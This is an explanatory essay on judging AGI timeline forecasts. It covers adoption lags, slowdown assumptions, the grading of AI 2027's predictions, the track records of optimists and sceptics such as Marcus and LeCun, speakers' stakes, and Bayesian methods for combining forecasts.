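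Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulations. They think this delay could change, and want people to ask whether regulators could make trials faster and what prevents more testing by computer simulation. Forecasting AI's effects therefore requires forecasting how institutions will respond.

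Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had made a longer version of the argument, comparing AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades. The large gains came after owners redesigned factory layouts around electric power, instead of just replacing the steam engine with a motor. Similarly, if a company gives every employee an AI system but keeps its old approval process, work may wait just as long for approval.

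But AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for anyone else. They can use a model before they release it, their staff know how to work with it, and no regulator has to approve an experiment on a small network. Anthropic's employees were already reporting large gains from an unreleased model in October. The SAR milestone also depends only on whether a company would prefer AI researchers to human ones, so AI could reach it while most hospitals and law firms still work much as they do today.

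This reply seems right about AI research. That means slow adoption is a good reason to expect a delay between SAR or TED-AI and full automation, or between a new drug and a healthier population, but it isn't by itself a good reason to give late dates for SAR or TED-AI. In many arguments about "when AI will change everything", people confuse when AI will reach a milestone with when the wider effects will follow.

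However, AI companies depend partly on adoption. If businesses adopt AI slowly, revenue may grow too slowly to pay for larger training runs and the other computing power that research needs. Although an AI company can redesign its own workflow in a week, it has to wait for other companies to build chip factories, power stations and power lines.

Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and plan to measure how close it is. They doubt that current tests measure this well, because most use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This argument is separate from the one about adoption, because if it is right, even companies that adopt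 AI without delay would have to wait for better models before they could automate their research.

### What if companies or governments slow AI down?

The AI Futures Project's forecast of SAR in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. LEAP's forecast of an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 has no such condition, so its panelists had to allow for treaties, wars and anything else that might delay AI. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. News reports often leave out these conditions when they shorten a forecast to a year.

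Dropping the condition can change whether an event sounds likely. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown. Her overall probability is

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 47.5%.

She could truthfully say that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 without a slowdown, and that it probably won't arrive in 2027.

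Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slowed AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He adds that the dates would be later if AI labs or governments acted together to pace or pause development.

A slowdown might also affect some milestones more than others. An agreement not to train larger models could delay TED-AI while businesses kept adopting existing models. A ban on AI in certain professions would delay full automation but might have little effect on research inside AI companies.

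Forecasts can influence the policies they depend on. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think SAR is close. If governments and companies follow that advice and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecast will be neither confirmed nor refuted, because it applied only if there was no pause, and nobody will know what would have happened without one.

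## How should confident and sceptical claims be weighed?

The same questions apply to people who expect AGI soon and to people who doubt it. Does the claim have a date and a clear test? How did the speaker's earlier claims turn out? What does the speaker gain if people believe it? What evidence would change the speaker's mind?

### Can anyone check the claim?

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is an example of a checkable forecast. It makes ten predictions about what AI will be able to do by the end of the year, two in each of five fields. Each field has an easier task, with an estimated chance of about 80%, and a harder one, with a chance of about 20%. One of the easier tasks is playing Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. If the estimates are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

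Most public claims are vaguer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", at least as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a test, in which the AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without people, most remote scientific work, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

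Whether a forecast is judged right can depend on the test used. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from a small anonymous website, marks this prediction as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That rise shows Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't show that his prediction about skill was wrong, because a hospital may hire more radiologists even if software reads some scans better than they do.

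### How has *AI 2027* held up?

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, made many measurable predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on them had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so 12 months of progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. In July they put the pace closer to 75%, at which the same progress would take 16 months.

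| Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | It reached about $20 billion |
| AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that valuation by October |
| AI agents that act as personal assistants appear in mid-2025 but struggle to win many users | Correct |
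| AI speeds up AI software research by a predicted amount | Well behind |

Grouping the predictions into categories gave an overall figure of 58–66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%. Coding time horizons were slightly ahead of a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores, data centre construction and similar measures, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. By the group's own estimate, AI's help with research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue, which is a better sign of usefulness than a benchmark, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

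Nine months after the grading, Lifland and colleagues wrote that METR's assessment of Anthropic put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. A change this large suggests that nobody can yet measure the speedup well, even though the group's forecasts depend on it more than on anything else in the table.

The group also graded its own predictions. In August, Lifland and colleagues dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. The effect on their new range of 70–90% is hard to know. Still, they published their predictions in advance and their grades in a public spreadsheet, which few other forecasters have done.

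### Why did the group's dates move later and then earlier?

For years, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have recorded their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI Futures Project's TED-AI milestone. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the figures up to January 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
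| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the group's model, in Lifland's case |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons, and the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 |
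| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods that gave similar answers |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the authors | Same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

It is reasonable to change a forecast, but the direction of the next change shouldn't be predictable. If it is, the forecaster should have made the change already. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. Five moves in the same direction suggest that he was giving new evidence too little weight, although five real surprises could have produced the same pattern. Since then the group has moved its forecasts in both directions, which is more reassuring.

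The speed of the latest revisions is less reassuring. Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later in nine months, then back by about as much in the next ten. Any of these dates used for planning is likely to change again. In April, AI Futures gave some weight to researchers at AI companies repeating their early predictions, but gave more to measured progress in coding.

### Why isn't the most likely year the median?

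Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is only 28%. The headline "expert predicts AGI in 2027" would be misleading, because the forecaster thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then.

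If the forecaster later moves her median by one year, to the end of 2030, a reporter who compares 2030 with the old headline will report a three-year delay.

According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers made this mistake in early 2026. They compared an output of the group's new model with the year the group had previously considered most likely. They also took that output for Kokotajlo's view, although it was based on Lifland's estimates, which put AGI later than Kokotajlo's did. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for AGI later, but the newspapers exaggerated the change.

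The authors had partly invited this confusion by naming their scenario after a year. When they released it, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that things would move at least that fast, but few people who saw only the title would have guessed this.

### Have company leaders been too confident?

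Company leaders have made some clear errors. Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this as false in the sense that matters. Redwood Research agreed that it hadn't come true, but pointed out that the share of code is a poor measure. AI was probably writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to the company's products, yet the staff said Claude made them only 20–40% faster.

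Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence would arrive that year or "next year for sure". The second deadline is the end of this month. When someone keeps postponing a prediction by a year, the latest date deserves little weight.

Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. But this was a convenience sample, and people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect rapid progress. AI Forecast Ledger has the same problem because it looks for the "loudest" predictions. It counted one success among five settled forecasts, which is better evidence about loud predictions than about AI forecasts in general.

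Todd scored forecasts from broader groups over 18 months and got the opposite result. Superforecasters, AI experts and the public had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

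The forecasts that predicted progress in mathematics too late were worse than almost any of those that predicted progress too early. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that a week before the hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

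A single bad input can make a careful forecast far too slow. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on an older forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Her forecasts of company spending and the price of computation were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate (1.3⁵) and 243 times as efficient at the second (3⁵).

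### Is Anthropic's prediction on track?

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is still open, but Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to milestones that can be checked sooner. By June 2026, AI would need to usually complete engineering tasks inside an AI company that take a person two weeks, and by September, tasks that take many months. To estimate the length of the tasks AI can usually complete there, Redwood suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon.

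GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one working week in September would then correspond to about 20 hours of a company's own engineering work, well short of even the June requirement of two weeks. Unreleased models may be better, but they would have to be far better to meet the September requirement.

Redwood's reasons for doubt have also weakened. In late 2025 it gave the prediction about a 6% chance, mainly because METR's trend implied a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. Astra passed that mark more than three months early. So 6% now looks too low, but measured progress still doesn't support Anthropic's date.

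### What happened after Marcus declared the game over?

In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus (2025) wrote in October that hopes of LLMs leading to AGI had collapsed, and he listed five recent events. A paper from Apple had found that reasoning models still failed on problems unlike their training data. GPT-5 had arrived late and disappointed people. Sutton had agreed with his criticisms of LLMs. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, had said that AGI was a decade away. Demis Hassabis had publicly corrected an OpenAI researcher's exaggerated claims about mathematics.

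The evidence from mathematics was out of date within a year. Marcus's clearest error was to call a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". Todd lists Schmidt among the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games also weakens the Apple paper's argument, though AI's trouble with open-ended work gives that argument some support. Sutton's and Karpathy's views are still worth considering, but as opinions rather than test results.

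Marcus's main conclusions have not been disproved. AGI hadn't arrived in October 2025, and he was right that it wasn't about to arrive in the next few months. Whether LLMs can lead to it is still an open question. But by saying "game over", he implied that it was settled, and the following year's progress shows that he was far too confident about that.

Marcus makes dated predictions and scores them. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. One of these, which Taylor also judged correct, was that no system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks that year. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus lists the original predictions by level of confidence and admits he was "flat out wrong about investors", who put far more money into OpenAI than he expected.

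But many of the 17 predictions were easy. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and that hallucinations would "continue to haunt" generative AI. A good way to judge such a prediction is to imagine its opposite. Very few people expected hallucinations to disappear in 2025, so predicting that they would continue shows little insight.

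Predicting little change is often a good strategy. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a large tournament about threats to humanity's survival. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A sceptic can therefore build up an excellent record in years when little changes and still fail to predict a major change.

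### How did Marcus respond to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but argued that it depended on months of guidance from a brilliant mathematician, and on Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing similar. In 2024, he had correctly predicted that methods with automatic checks would help mathematics more than other fields.

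Two of his other arguments are weaker. He says that if AGI had arrived, Claude wouldn't have needed a mathematician's help. But almost no human could prove the Riemann hypothesis alone either, so needing help doesn't show that a system is below human level. He also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which didn't generalise to much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and does many kinds of office work.

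In October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI's new mathematical system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a trick that works only where a program can check the answers. To judge, he wanted OpenAI to disclose the procedure, architecture, training and failure rate. This is a much better position than "game over", because new information could change it.

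Marcus has also bet on his views. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, so his acceptance of these terms suggests great confidence. Marcus's acceptance is much weaker evidence of confidence, because anyone who gave Brundage less than a 91% chance should have been happy to take the same side. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025, before most of the progress described here.

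### What about LeCun and Chollet?

Yann LeCun's claim that human-level AI is about a decade away is still pending in the AI Forecast Ledger, and only an early arrival could settle it soon. His claim that LLMs will never get there has no deadline, so if they haven't reached human level by 2035, he can say he was right while his opponents argue that LLMs need a little longer. His claims about world models, the alternative he favours, are easier to test. If they are the better route, robots that use them should start to outperform robots built on language models at unfamiliar tasks. The results so far are mixed.

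François Chollet has done more than most sceptics to make his view testable, by creating the ARC-AGI benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than the typical person, contrary to ARC Prize's expectations. ARC Prize published the result and called it a large change, which is the right way to respond to a failed prediction.

Chollet also suggested that the AI bubble would burst in 2026, according to Taylor. AI shares fell this autumn, but Anthropic's November IPO was still the largest on record, so "burst" seems too strong. The prediction is also a weak test of LLMs, because shares can crash even when the technology works, as British railway shares did in the 1840s.

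### Who gains from being believed?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell LLMs, and they can raise money more easily if investors think AGI is close. LeCun's AMI Labs raised money on the premise that LLMs are the wrong approach, and Sutton has his own company. Marcus has argued for hybrid systems for decades and writes a newsletter that depends on paying readers. Academics may lose students and grants if scaling is enough, since few universities can afford a large training run. The AI Futures Project would have much less influence if everyone thought AGI was 50 years away.

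So almost everyone in the debate has an interest in one of the answers. This matters because an interested person might make the same claim whether or not it was true. Suppose you give AGI a 30% chance of arriving within three years. The head of an AI company then says it will. You think he would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Your probability should rise only to

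(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

His statement is weak evidence, but it should lower your estimate only if you think he was more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. For the same reason, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Marcus's praise for the Riemann proof is one example, and an AI company's admission that its models had stopped improving would be another.

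A stake in the result also matters less when outsiders can check the work. Anthropic gained from the Riemann proof, which came out in the same month as Anthropic's IPO, but a proof checker gives the same answer whoever benefits. Readers can't check METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup in this way, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

Discounting people's views because of who they are can go wrong too. When Lifland's median was 2060, he was deliberately correcting for the idea that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. That selection effect is probably real, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI was improving, and within four years he had moved his median nearly 30 years earlier.

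### How can someone combine two forecasts?

Suppose Amara gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 55% chance of existing by the end of 2028, and Ben gives it 20%. The simplest way to combine their forecasts is a weighted average. With equal weights, it is

0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 37.5%.

Someone who trusts Amara more might give her three-quarters of the weight. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 35.6% with equal weights. The weights usually affect the result more than the formula does.

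Now suppose that by mid-2027 an AI system plans and completes a three-month research project alone, and outside experts prefer its results to those of human teams. Amara and Ben agree that this had a 60% chance of happening if SAR is coming by the end of 2028, and a 15% chance otherwise. The equal-weight pool becomes

(0.375 × 0.60) / (0.375 × 0.60 + 0.625 × 0.15) ≈ 71%.

If mid-2027 passes without such a result, the likelihoods are 40% and 85%, and the pool falls to 22%.

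| Weight on Amara | Pool before | If the result appears | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 29% | 62% | 16% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 71% | 22% |
| 75% | 46% | 77% | 29% |

The result would change the forecast more than any choice of weights in the table, and it would also be a reason to change the weights. Amara's forecast implied a 40% chance of this result and Ben's implied 24%, so she would have predicted it better. If they started with equal weights, hers should rise to about 62%. Amara's forecast would rise to 83% and Ben's to 50%, and averaging these with the new weights gives 71% again.

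However, past records seldom justify weighting some claims much more heavily than others. In the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute studied, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants was small and could have been due to chance.

### When does averaging fail?

The average forecast can be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people both give SAR a 20% chance, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely if SAR is coming as if it isn't. Each moves to 43%, so their average is also 43%. But someone who saw both pieces would multiply the odds by nine and reach 69%.

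If both forecasters had read the same report, 43% would be the right estimate, and it would still be right if 100 people had read it. This is a serious problem now because METR's assessment of Anthropic has influenced so many forecasts. If ten forecasters moved to 2027 after reading it, their forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

One person's forecasting methods can agree because they share that person's assumptions. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when automated coding will arrive gave almost the same date "independently". The methods used different data (time horizons, coding speedups and revenue), but he had guessed important inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore some evidence for that date, but less than agreement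 between three separate teams would provide.

Averaging also fails when the forecasts are about different events. If Amara's 55% is for an AI that can do what most people can, and Ben's 20% is for one that beats every expert, both can be right, and their average of 37.5% isn't the probability of either event. Members of the same group can also forecast different events. Until August, some members of the AI Futures Project assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, although the group's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns.

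Finally, people may disagree about what a result would mean, as Erdil and Lifland do about benchmark scores. Suppose Ben thinks the successful research project would have a 50% chance of happening even if SAR wasn't coming by the end of 2028. He would then move only from 20% to 23%, while Amara would move to 83%. Averaging their new forecasts would give 53%, which neither of them believes. It would be more useful to find out why Ben thinks an AI could complete such a project and still be far from replacing researchers, and then look for a way to test his reason.
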